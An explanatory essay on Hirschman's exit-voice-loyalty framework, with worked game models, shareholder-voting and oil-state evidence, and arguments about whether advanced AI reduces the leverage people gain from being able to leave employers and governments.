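# Does advanced AI weaken people's power to hold institutions to account by leaving?

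## How the option to leave holds institutions in check

People restrain firms and governments partly by leaving them and partly by being able to leave. Customers switch suppliers, workers quit and citizens emigrate, and an institution that expects such departures has a reason to behave better. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. A newer question is whether this restraint still works when firms and states that operate across the world rely on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

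People who are unhappy with an institution can leave it, which Hirschman calls *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he calls *voice*. Exit includes switching supplier, quitting a job, withdrawing money and emigrating. A shopkeeper might switch supplier when the price of the software that holds her stock lists and accounts rises by a third. A nurse might quit when her hospital begins to change shifts at a day's notice, and a journalist might emigrate when the government starts to close newspapers. They could also use voice, through complaints, votes, appeals, lawsuits or protests. Many people do one and then the other, like a nurse who complains for a year and then resigns.

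*Loyalty* is the attachment that keeps people in an institution they could leave. A nurse is loyal in this sense if she stays because she believes in the hospital, rather than because nobody else is hiring. People who care about an institution put off leaving it and complain in the meantime. *Effective Voice*, by the media researchers Frey and Schneider (2020), quotes the 1970 book's phrase for this, that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice". Game theorists who later formalised the framework use "loyalty" to mean only staying and accepting things as they are.

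Hirschman thought economists admired competition so much that they overlooked complaint. Political scientists, in his view, made the opposite mistake of overlooking exit, so in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) set out to show them how much of politics depends on people's ability to leave.

### What leaving can do

Exit can do six things. The first is to warn managers that something has gone wrong. If more nurses resign from a hospital, its managers can count how many left, but they cannot tell from the count that the rota drove them out. Hirschman (1980), in an article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and first published in 1974, contrasts the rich detail of a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Exit may give no warning at all where every supplier is about equally bad and unhappy customers rotate among them. Each firm then gains new customers as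 fast as it loses old ones, so its managers see a steady total.

Leaving also penalises the institution, which loses money, labour, skill or tax revenue whether or not the person who leaves means to punish it. A departure usually both warns and penalises, but it can warn without penalising. For example, a museum funded by a fixed grant loses no money when its visitors stop coming.

Outsiders, too, can use departures to compare an institution with its rivals. Hirschman took an example from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's 1944 account of the Nambikuara of Brazil. When a chief demanded too much, or failed to find enough food in hard times, families left for a band they believed was better managed. Everyone else could then compare bands by whether they were growing or shrinking. Hirschman suspected that the bands losing members improved in response, since otherwise a few bands would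 have absorbed all the rest. He admitted that anthropologists had recorded little about this, and that bands might instead have stopped growing because they worked badly above a certain size.

Leaving gives a person refuge even if the institution never changes. A journalist who reaches a safe country is safer whatever happens to the newspapers back home. Hirschman found this idea in Rousseau, whose "savage" loses a scuffle over a meal and looks for food elsewhere.

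People who stay may also gain, because the threat of exit limits how much the institution can take from them. The software supplier would lose too many customers if it raised its price far enough, and this limits what it can charge the rest. Hirschman recounts that rulers in 17th- and 18th-century Europe faced a similar limit as commerce created more wealth that could cross borders. Montesquieu's list of such wealth included money, bills of exchange, company stocks and ships. Owners could not move land and buildings out of a greedy king's reach. But the limit protects those who stay only as long as the institution has to treat them like those who might leave. If a supplier can identify the customers who might leave and offer discounts only to them, it can charge the rest more.

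Finally, exit can back up voice. If a hospital across town is hiring, managers will listen more carefully to the nurse who asks for a fairer rota. Her threat to leave has to be *credible*, meaning that she would be better off leaving than staying if they ignored her. A credible threat may get her the fairer rota without her having to leave.

### When leaving restrains an institution

The option to leave restrains an institution when people have a different alternative, they can leave without too much hardship, leaving puts them beyond the institution's reach, and the institution loses something when they go. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

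Suppose the shopkeeper can move her records in an afternoon at no charge, and her old supplier would miss her money, but every rival has also raised its price by a third. She has several other suppliers to choose from, but no reason to switch. A job applicant faces a similar problem when many employers screen candidates with the same or similar models, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. If one employer refuses him, the others are likely to refuse him too. With emigration, the alternative has to be somewhere people could imagine living. Hirschman thought Fidel Castro was lucky that so many Cubans saw Miami as a satisfactory second home. He expected that permission to leave would tempt hardly anyone in a country such as Japan.

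A better and cheaper rival may not be enough to make the shopkeeper leave if eight years of her accounts are in a format that only her current supplier's software can open. Her *switching cost*, the money, time, data and relationships she would lose by moving, may well exceed what she would save. In 1970 Hirschman treated exit as more or less free for anyone not held back by loyalty, but four years later he conceded that he had taken this too much for granted. His example was a firm that spends time and money teaching a specialised supplier to make what it needs. If the firm switches, it has to spend that time and money again, and the old supplier loses whatever it had put into the relationship.

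The journalist may have savings, a visa and a government that badly wants to keep him, and still be no freer abroad, because the government's agents read his messages and threaten his parents at home. *Reach* is an institution's ability to affect people who have left it or never joined it. When a government uses its reach to intimidate or punish critics abroad, this is called *transnational repression*. Firms have a milder form of reach. A company can keep a credit record or a photograph of someone who closed an account years ago or never had one.

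*Dependence* is how much the institution loses if the person leaves, and it can be zero or negative. A hospital that plans to cut forty posts has little to lose from forty resignations. In Hirschman's reading, Castro wanted very little voice in Cuba but did not want the all-powerful secret police needed to silence his opponents at home, so he let as many of them leave as possible. The departures helped him politically, although the country lost more skilled workers than he had expected.

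A company that depends on its users doesn't always lose when one of them leaves an online community. Frey and Schneider argue that when a user leaves one community on a platform in disgust, the company that runs the platform may even gain, because the user is still on the platform and the company can add the departure to the profile it uses to sell advertising. They give no figures, so their reasoning shows that an apparent exit can be harmless to a firm, but not how often it is.

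A person's *outside option* is the best they can get by leaving an institution. It depends on whether a different alternative exists, whether they can manage the move, and whether they will be beyond the institution's reach afterward. A good outside option is enough to escape an institution. But leaving hurts the institution, and threatening to leave influences it, only if the institution also depends on the person.

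### Leaving and complaining

Hirschman's best-known claim is that easy exit makes people less willing to use voice but makes the voice they do use more effective. Complaining takes time, its result is uncertain, and much of the benefit goes to others who did nothing, so a person with a good alternative will usually just leave. But managers listen to a complaint when the person making it could leave. People without an exit may therefore complain a great deal with little effect, while those who can leave effortlessly hardly bother to complain. Hirschman doubted that any mix of exit and voice would stay ideal for long. Exit can also increase voice, as it did in East Germany in 1989, when mass departures helped set off protest.

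The effect of leaving also depends on who leaves. In one of Hirschman's examples, a publicly funded school declines, and the parents who care most about quality and can afford private schools move their children there. These parents would have noticed the decline first and complained the most. The school is left with families who complain less or cannot leave, and because it is publicly funded, it has no financial reason to recover. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly can sometimes be better than a little competition, because it keeps the most demanding people inside. As Frey and Schneider recall, he used the term "lazy monopolist" for an institution that faces little pressure to improve because its most demanding and richest customers can go elsewhere.

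But being unable to leave can also make people fight harder. A standard theory of elections predicted that party members far from the political centre would have no power, since they had nowhere else to go and the party had to win over voters in the middle. Hirschman answered with two American nominations, Barry Goldwater's by the Republicans in 1964 and George McGovern's by the Democrats in 1972. He argued that members who could not leave had used voice with special energy and won. Two conventions are weak evidence, and these members had a vote that bound the party, which most customers and employees lack.

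Frey and Schneider highlight this difference by using *effective voice* for speech that has a binding effect through a transparent process, and *affective voice* for speech that can only move or persuade. A ballot is effective voice, while a furious post is affective voice even if a million people read it, because the company can still ignore it. Voice can also get its force from *sanctioning power*, the ability of those who complain, or of a body acting for them, to penalize the institution. A regulator that can fine the shopkeeper's supplier has sanctioning power, and the shopkeeper benefits from it even if she has no rival supplier to turn to.

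### Who could leave before AI

Leaving has never been equally open to everyone. Hirschman argued that differences in income and wealth make some people far more able to leave than others. He was replying to some economists who had praised "voting with one's feet", or moving to a better-run town, as more efficient than politics. In the United States, racial discrimination made the unequal ability to leave worse, and Hirschman blamed this inequality for ghettos and the partial ruin of the big cities.

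People who cannot leave seem more willing to speak up. In 1966 the political scientists Orbell and Uno asked residents of Columbus, Ohio, how they planned to respond to problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman, who reported the survey, attributed this to segregated housing, which made it harder for Black residents to move. The survey recorded only intentions in one city, and it doesn't show whether the city government listened.

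Institutions have also deliberately stopped people from leaving. In thinly populated country, people could walk away from a bad chief and live off unclaimed land. Yet Hirschman noted that where lords needed labourers, the same abundance of land plausibly encouraged slavery, because free people would have had little reason to stay and work for them. His earlier 1974 article offered a rough theorem about rulers: of the suppression of exit, the suppression of voice and the amount of repression, a state can control only two. Stalin's Soviet Union suppressed exit and voice completely, which resulted in repression on a scale that, in Hirschman's view, its rulers had not fully intended. He did not want to make too much of the theorem. It assumes that watching and punishing people takes a lot of a ruler's resources.

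### The question about AI

*Advanced AI* here means general-purpose models that can read, write, program, make judgements and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the products and agents that run on them. This definition excludes older scoring software and ordinary surveillance tools, although much of the best evidence about leaving concerns those technologies or predates computers. That evidence can show how a mechanism works, but applying it to advanced AI requires further inference.

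An *AI-enabled institution with global reach* is a firm or government that uses AI to replace workers, sell, hire, monitor or make decisions, and whose services, decisions or surveillance affect people in many countries. Examples include a developer whose models run inside thousands of other companies and a state that uses AI to track its emigrants online. A hospital that buys a chatbot does not qualify, although its nurses may be affected by firms that do.

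The question is whether such institutions' use of advanced AI reduces the influence people have over them by leaving or credibly threatening to leave. The right comparison is with what the same shopkeeper, nurse or journalist could have achieved without AI, not with a perfectly competitive market or a world of open borders, since most people never had either. AI could reduce the influence of exit by making the alternatives more alike, making it harder to leave, extending an institution's reach or reducing its dependence on the people who might go. It could also have the opposite effect on any of these, for instance by making it easy to convert eight years of accounts for a rival's software. The answer may well differ between customers, workers and citizens. If exit does lose influence, it also matters how far complaint, voting, appeal and protest can replace it, especially for people who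 have no sanctioning power and cannot credibly threaten to leave.

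## What formal models say about leaving and complaining

Hirschman claimed that managers listen to people who could leave, but also that people who cannot leave sometimes fight harder and win. Economists and political scientists have since written formal models to work out when leaving and complaining succeed. These models can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold in a particular hospital or country.

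### A game of leaving, complaining and staying

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes a game between a citizen and a government that has just taken something from her. The game also applies to employers. Suppose a hospital cancels a bonus a nurse has already earned. She can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing. If she complains, the hospital either restores the bonus or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then decides whether to leave or stay.

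The bonus is given a value of 1, and everything else is measured against it. E is what the nurse gains by leaving, compared with staying without the bonus, and it is negative if leaving would make her worse off. L is what the hospital gains by keeping her. c is what she loses by complaining, in time, effort and perhaps her manager's goodwill, and it is 0.3 in the three worked cases. The table lists the nurse's payoff first and the hospital's second.

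| What happens | Payoffs | Good job offer, hospital needs her (E = 0.4, L = 1.5) | No good offer, hospital needs her (E = −0.2, L = 1.5) | Good job offer, hospital needs her less (E = 0.4, L = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E; 1 | 0.4; 1 | −0.2; 1 | 0.4; 1 |
| She stays silent | 0; 1 + L | 0; 2.5 | 0; 2.5 | 0; 1.8 |
| She complains and gets the bonus back | 1 − c; L | 0.7; 1.5 | 0.7; 1.5 | 0.7; 0.8 |
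| She complains, the hospital ignores her, she leaves | E − c; 1 | 0.1; 1 | −0.5; 1 | 0.1; 1 |
| She complains, the hospital ignores her, she stays | −c; 1 + L | −0.3; 2.5 | −0.3; 2.5 | −0.3; 1.8 |

We can solve the game by working back from the last decision. If the hospital ignored her complaint, a nurse with a good job offer would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying would give her −0.3. A hospital that needs her gets 1.5 if it restores the bonus and 1 if it keeps the bonus and loses her, so it would restore the bonus. She expects this, so she complains and gets her bonus back. Her payoff is 0.7, compared with 0.4 for leaving without complaining and 0 for staying silent.

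Without the job offer, the nurse would stay even if the hospital ignored her complaint, because leaving would give her −0.5 and staying −0.3. The hospital would therefore ignore any complaint, since it could keep both the bonus and the nurse. Complaining would only leave her 0.3 worse off, so she says nothing, even though the hospital needs her as much as before.

In the last case, she has the job offer again, but the hospital needs her less, perhaps because software now does part of her work. If she complained, the hospital would ignore her and let her leave, because 1 is more than 0.8, and she would be 0.3 worse off for having complained. So she leaves at once, and the hospital doesn't change.

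In this game, a threat to leave is credible when E is above 0, and the institution depends on the person when L is above 1. A complaint can succeed only if both are true. A person can therefore lose influence because their outside option gets worse or because the institution depends on them less, and the two losses need different remedies. A law that made it easier to change jobs could restore the influence of the nurse with no good offer. It would also help the nurse whom the hospital needs less, who might get 0.6 instead of 0.4 by leaving. But the hospital would have no new reason to restore the bonus in that case.

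A small loss may make no difference. If the value of the first nurse's job offer fell from 0.4 to 0.1, she would still leave a hospital that ignored her, so the hospital would still give way. She loses all her influence at once, when E reaches 0. A real hospital employs many nurses with different offers, so its staff would lose influence more gradually, as E reached 0 for one nurse after another.

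A very good outside option can also prevent a complaint that would have worked. If the nurse's offer were worth 0.8, she would gain more by leaving than by winning back her bonus. Clark and colleagues make this point about wealthy parents who leave a public school they could have forced to reform.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

The nurse with no good offer stays silent, and so does a nurse who is happy with the hospital. Their manager cannot tell them apart by counting complaints, so silence does not prove that people consent, or that the institution could manage without them. Clark and colleagues warn against concluding that the governments of China and North Korea do not rely on their citizens' support just because protest there is rare. Departures are ambiguous too. A nurse may leave because the hospital would have ignored her complaint, or because her offer was so good that she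 did not bother to complain.

In a longer version of the game, the institution first decides whether to take the benefit. It takes nothing from people it needs who could leave, because it would have to give the benefit back or lose them. The people with the most influence therefore never have to complain or leave, so the number of complaints or resignations is a poor measure of how much influence people have.

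In the basic game, people complain only when they expect to win, so the game cannot explain complaints that fail. Clark and colleagues explain them by adding uncertainty. A nurse with an offer worth 0.4 may not know whether the hospital needs her enough to give way. With the payoffs above, she should complain if she thinks there is at least an even chance that it will give way. If it does not, she leaves with a payoff of 0.1.

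People who are bluffing can benefit when the hospital doesn't know who would really leave. Suppose the hospital needs all its nurses (L = 1.5) but does not know which of them have good offers. It will restore everyone's bonus if at least two thirds of those who complain would really leave. If it could tell them apart, it would restore the bonus only to those with offers. Clark and colleagues therefore advise people with nowhere to go not to reveal that.

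### Does complaint always need exit behind it?

Clark and colleagues conclude that voice is ineffective without a credible threat to exit. This is a stronger claim than Hirschman's, and it depends partly on what they mean by exit. For them, a person exits whenever she withdraws her loyalty, including by working less or voting against the government. So citizens who stay and vote a government out have used exit, though most people would call voting a form of voice.

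They also assume that a complaint harms the institution equally whether or not it gives way. A noisy protest may embarrass the hospital, but the embarrassment cannot affect the hospital's decision if it is the same either way. Sanctioning power is different because the penalty can depend on whether the institution refuses.

Suppose we add to their game a tribunal that fines the hospital for ignoring a valid complaint. The nurse with no good offer now wins if the fine is above 1, the value of the bonus. For the nurse with a good offer whom the hospital needs less, a fine above 0.2 is enough, because the hospital would also lose her if it refused. A penalty can therefore substitute for the threat of leaving, but it has to be larger when people cannot leave.

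### Wealth that can move

Rulers who want to raise taxes face a choice much like the hospital's. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government in need of revenue may do well to bargain with taxpayers, deferring to their policy preferences so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers may get a better bargain if they can move their assets more easily.

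The rise of parliaments in Western Europe inspired Bates and Lien's model. In Clark and colleagues' retelling, economic power in England had shifted by the 17th century from a few great landowners to wool producers, merchants and financiers. The crown could easily count the land's output, but the newer kinds of wealth were easier to hide and move. To keep raising money, the crown had to listen to the people who owned this wealth.

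Clark and colleagues also model the ruler's choice. Suppose an investor earns 100 a year and needs a year to move the money elsewhere. A ruler can tax the earnings at 20% every year, or raise the rate to 50%, collect 50 once and lose the investor. If the ruler values each year's revenue at 90% of the previous year's, the steady 20 is worth 200, so the low rate is better. If the ruler values each year's revenue at only half of the previous year's, the steady 20 is worth 40, so taking the 50 is better. The threat to move wealth therefore restrains a patient ruler more than one who is desperate for money, for example to fight a war. A landowner who can't move pays the high rate in either case.

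In his 1978 article, Hirschman traces enthusiasm for this restraint to the 18th century. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay, because it let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, which made a ruler's sudden seizures ineffective. Adam Smith wrote that officials could always find out how much land someone owned, but rarely how much capital, and that intrusive tax inspectors might drive the owners of capital abroad. David Hume approved less of people who lived off government debt, because they had no ties to the state and could enjoy their income anywhere.

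By the 1970s Hirschman saw capital flight as a serious menace, because rich people could use it, or the threat of it, to block taxes on their privileges and reforms meant to share growth more fairly. Clark and colleagues likewise note that the "benefit" a government takes away may be an unfair advantage over other citizens. Exit can make a government more responsive to the people able to leave, without improving it for everyone else.

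Hirschman expected capital flight to be a weaker weapon in the largest and most powerful countries. Owners of capital there felt they had nowhere else to go, so they would have to defend capitalism in public and concede some reforms. He thought Victorian England and the 20th-century United States fitted this pattern, but admitted his simple model did not explain an important group of small countries.

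Historians and political scientists also disagree about whether tax bargains created parliaments. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that English kings were already strong when Parliament took shape in the 13th century. They compelled nobles to attend and ordered towns and counties to send representatives who could make binding commitments on their behalf. In France, where social groups were free enough to bargain hard over taxes, representation never became the basis of national government. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may matter once a parliament exists. On this account, movable wealth may help explain what people later gained from parliaments, but not how parliaments began.

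A government can come to depend less on its citizens even when everyone's outside option stays the same. A government that relies on oil revenue needs less from its taxpayers, which is one reason Clark and colleagues give for the link between oil wealth and authoritarian rule. Yet oil did not undermine democracy in Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States. Clark and colleagues point out that these countries had well-established democratic institutions before the oil money arrived.

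This suggests that people who expect to lose their leverage can insist, while a ruler still needs them, on institutions that will bind him later. He can promise to respect their wishes, but they have little reason to believe the promise if he may not need them tomorrow.

### When voting works better than leaving

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models voice as a binding vote, so it does not need the threat of exit. In the model, a firm's pollution does harm h, which the firm can remove at cost d. Cleaning up makes society better off when h is greater than d. Some people care about others to a degree λ, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 0.1 would give up as much as 10 cents to do other people a dollar's worth of good.

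Suppose the shareholders vote on whether the firm must clean up, and each of them votes as if their own vote will decide it. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the firm loses s × d if it cleans up. Other people avoid harm h, but the other shareholders bear the rest of the cost. The shareholder therefore votes to clean up if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d.

If s is tiny, the shareholder's own loss is close to zero, and anyone with a λ above 0 votes to clean up whenever h is greater than d. The vote therefore produces the best outcome for society as long as most shareholders care even slightly about others. No shareholder can leave the cost to the rest, because once the vote passes they all pay, including those who voted against.

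Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984, DuPont chose to release a toxic chemical, PFOA, into the Ohio River rather than spend about $19 million on incinerating it. Estimates based on court documents put the social cost of the pollution at $350 million.

The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of the company, would have lost $3.8 million from incineration. Under the formula, a shareholder with that stake would vote for incineration only if their λ were above about 0.011. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have lost 19 cents, so almost any concern for others would have been enough to vote for it. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

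Investors who sell their shares in protest, or *divest*, usually achieve less. Their sales push down the price of polluting firms, and investors who care less about pollution buy the cheap shares. If a fraction μ of investors divest, the fraction of firms that clean up is

μ − k × μ × (1 − μ),

where k is larger if cleaning up is expensive or if other investors readily buy more shares. When k is 0.5, for example, divestment by 10% of investors gets only 5.5% of firms to clean up. When k is above 1, a small enough campaign has no effect.

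Individual investors also have little reason to divest. In the model, clean and dirty firms end up with the same share price, but clean firms earn less, so divesting costs money. If λ × h is below three quarters of d even for the investors who care most, nobody divests. With DuPont's figures, that means nobody divests if no investor has a λ above about 0.04. Every firm cleans up only if every investor divests, so some firms stay dirty if even a few investors care too little.

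Consumer boycotts have the same weakness, because less concerned shoppers buy the dirty goods when the price falls. Boycotters and divestors may also be tempted to return to dirty firms once other firms have cleaned up. Exit can also make society worse off, because people who care almost as much about strangers as about themselves may divest and get firms to clean up even when cleaning up costs more than the harm it prevents.

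In Broccardo and colleagues' model, exit works better than voting when most investors are selfish and the harm exceeds the cost of removing it. The majority will then vote to keep polluting, however great the harm. A minority who care enough can still divest or boycott without winning a vote, and this may get some firms to clean up, though never all of them. Exit campaigns may also change people's values, which the model takes as fixed. Broccardo and colleagues think they do this better than votes because newspapers can report each time someone famous joins.

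The studies they cite partly support their doubts about exit. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found in 1999 that divestment from South Africa under apartheid did not affect the share prices of South African companies. The evidence on boycotts is more mixed. Friedman found in 1985 that 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly succeeded, but did not examine whether lost sales or bad publicity was the reason.

The case for voting assumes that the vote binds the firm, but often it doesn't, or shareholders never get to hold one. As Broccardo and colleagues point out, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Facebook, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. US rules limit shareholders' influence over company policy, and fund managers may think the law obliges them to vote only in their clients' financial interests. Even after a successful vote, a selfish bidder may be able to buy the firm and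 undo the decision. Still, about 20% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues won a majority in 2021, up from 3% in 2016.

This model also gives votes only to shareholders, so the people who live beside the river depend on the shareholders' concern for them unless they own shares themselves. Customers and workers can boycott the firm, but Broccardo and colleagues do not model their complaints. The economists Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman have studied such complaints with a model and airline data.

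### What the models leave out

Clark and colleagues assume that a group of citizens has already solved the problem of acting together. In a real hospital, each nurse may prefer to let somebody else complain. Acting together can also change what the hospital stands to lose, since forty nurses who resign on the same day may close a ward even if the hospital could easily spare any one of them. The game also leaves out Hirschman's idea that people may put more energy into voice when they cannot leave, because it starts with a group that is already organised.

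Repression enters the game only as part of the cost of complaining. If c rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the nurse with an offer worth 0.4 leaves instead of complaining, even if the hospital needs her and would have given way. This leaves the hospital worse off, with 1 instead of 1.5. A real institution might still gain from punishing one person if this frightened everyone else into silence.

The game also treats the outside option as fixed, although governments can change it. Hirschman compares Ireland and East Germany, which both lost alarming numbers of people in the 1950s. Ireland adopted an economic development plan in 1958 to give people more reason to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people from leaving.

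Institutions can also influence what people know. In the basic game everyone knows the payoffs, and in Broccardo and colleagues' model everyone knows how much harm the pollution does. But if managers convince a nurse that nobody is hiring, she will behave as if she had nowhere else to go, even if she could get a good offer across town. Shareholders who care about others may vote for pollution if the firm persuades them that it is nearly harmless. Clark and colleagues also mention people who never consider complaining because it does not occur to them that they could change anything.

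## The arguments that advanced AI weakens exit, and the replies

In the game between the nurse and the hospital, the nurse's complaint stopped working once the hospital needed her less, perhaps because software did part of her job. Some writers expect advanced AI to put most people in her position with both governments and employers. Others expect AI to give people worse alternatives, make leaving harder or leave them with nowhere to go. These arguments are mostly about what institutions would have reason to do in the future. The closest thing to a test of them comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

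### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with what they want partly by voting, striking, boycotting and other deliberate acts. They also have influence without trying, because an institution that needs their labour has to keep them fit and willing to work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI replaced most of that labour, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike would not stop an employer that could use AI instead, and people without wages would have little money to withhold in a boycott.

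Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need made states more responsive. A state that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights to the people who would serve in it. It also had to limit the harm it did to the population its soldiers came from, since soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Automated weapons and surveillance would make that restraint less necessary.

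Large projects also depend on many people agreeing to work on them. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders with an AI workforce would have to persuade fewer people that a project was acceptable, and resignations in protest would do little to slow it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think governments and companies look after people who bring in money or who could threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley companies give their engineers free meals and do their laundry partly because an unhappy engineer might join a competitor. A company whose AI wrote all its software would have no reason to offer these perks. Drago and Laine also consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers.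 They reply that somebody still has to pay the teachers, and a state that does not need educated workers has less reason to.

This could weaken the threat of emigration. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from people's earnings. If a tenth of its people leave, and they earned about the average, it loses $8. If AI companies later supply $70 of every $100 and people's earnings only $30, the same departures cost it $3. It may even gain money overall, because it no longer pays for the emigrants' schools, health care and pensions.

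Emigrants can still find refuge if another country will admit them, but a country that no longer needs workers has less reason to admit foreign ones. Similarly, software that can do a nurse's work at one hospital can do it at another, so a job offer she has elsewhere may disappear too. Automation can therefore take away a person's alternatives while making the institution she wants to leave less dependent on her.

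People may gain leverage before they lose it. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, the best time to insist on binding institutions is while wages are still rising.

One reply is that people will still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, suggests that governments could redistribute the gains from AI, for example through a universal basic income, and that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate the technology. A binding vote does not need a threat of exit behind it, as the model of shareholder voting showed. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution would reverse the old relationship by making people depend on payments from a state that no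 longer needed their taxes. They also expect that elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws too complex for voters or politicians to follow. The two sides disagree about whether a vote still binds a government that could survive without the voters' money or military service.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegating decisions to AI from losing power permanently. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the decisions back, so relying on AI does not by itself disempower them. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A hospital that schedules its nurses with AI has not permanently lost control of scheduling if its managers could return to the old rota next month, but it is closer to doing so if nobody left at the hospital knows how to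 write one.

The argument also depends on rulers being able to trust their AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because other states and criminals can hack AI systems remotely, and autonomous agents do not respond to punishment, honour or loyalty as soldiers do. It also predicts that such a state would have more redundant and disaffected citizens. This point is weaker, because disaffected citizens do not threaten a government that can suppress them easily. The unreliability of AI is a better reason to doubt the argument, but it would no longer apply if AI became reliable.

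Not everyone who takes the danger seriously thinks it is likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes the collapse of democratic institutions under a radically concentrated economy as a *tail risk*, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Carvalho also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

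### The comparison with oil states

A *rentier state* gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxpayers. Drago and Laine think AI will create similar incentives in far more countries. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

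Rentier states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt.

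People whom a government does not need economically can still win concessions from it if they can threaten it. Drago and Laine doubt this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. They add that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the fear passes. They conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy already to avoid the problem, as Norway was when it found oil.

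Researchers disagree about whether oil holds back democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to hold it back. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person were counted as producers.

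They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and the profits went to the state. On this account, rulers became less dependent on citizens only once the state received the oil money.

The same may be true of AI. A government that can tax large AI companies at home might need its other taxpayers less. But if a country's hospitals and firms replace their staff with AI from foreign companies, its government loses the tax on those wages and may gain little in return. It would still depend on the people who still had jobs, and might try harder to keep them from leaving. AI could therefore make a few governments less dependent on their citizens and others more dependent.

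Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical than Andersen and Ross. They argue that if oil does block democracy, it does so almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also think the small states on the peninsula's eastern shore are misleading evidence, because researchers see only the ones that survived. When they correct for this, the evidence that oil blocks democracy disappears. Indonesia and Mexico were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, and both became democratic at the end of the 20th century. In Venezuela, oil arguably funded decades of democracy. Smith and Waldner attribute such differences to a country's political institutions and to which groups support its rulers.

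The record of oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. Governments that need their people's money less are free to neglect them, but only some do. These studies also measure whether countries became democratic, not whether a government with oil money cares less when people leave.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make its effects either stronger or weaker. Oil states still need people to fight, govern and get the oil to port, and because oil runs out, they have some reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that AI might remove both reasons to invest in people. On the other hand, an AI company can lose its customers to a better or cheaper model within months, whereas a country's oil does not become worthless when its neighbour finds more. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that oil companies had to contract with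 the governments that controlled the oil, while AI companies present themselves as suppliers of something any country can develop. A government has less bargaining power when it needs an AI company's product than when it controls oil that a company needs.

### Worse alternatives

People can switch only to what somebody else offers, and companies do not offer all their best AI to everyone. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and instead gave access to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) allows that the restriction may have been responsible, but objects that a single private firm made the decision alone, without public deliberation. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some unreleased models, and expects access to the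 best models to narrow if they become more dangerous or if competition weakens.

A model that outsiders cannot use may still affect them. Suppose the shopkeeper's software supplier is one of the selected partners. It uses the restricted model to improve its product, while its rivals have to work with a weaker model. The shopkeeper gets better software, but her alternatives are now further behind. If the supplier then raises its price by a third, she is less likely to leave than before.

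The gap could also widen over time. Hadshar describes how a company whose AI could do AI research might use each model to build the next one faster, until competitors could not catch up. But Hadshar also says that this feedback might be weak, and that strong competition could keep giving ordinary people access to better models.

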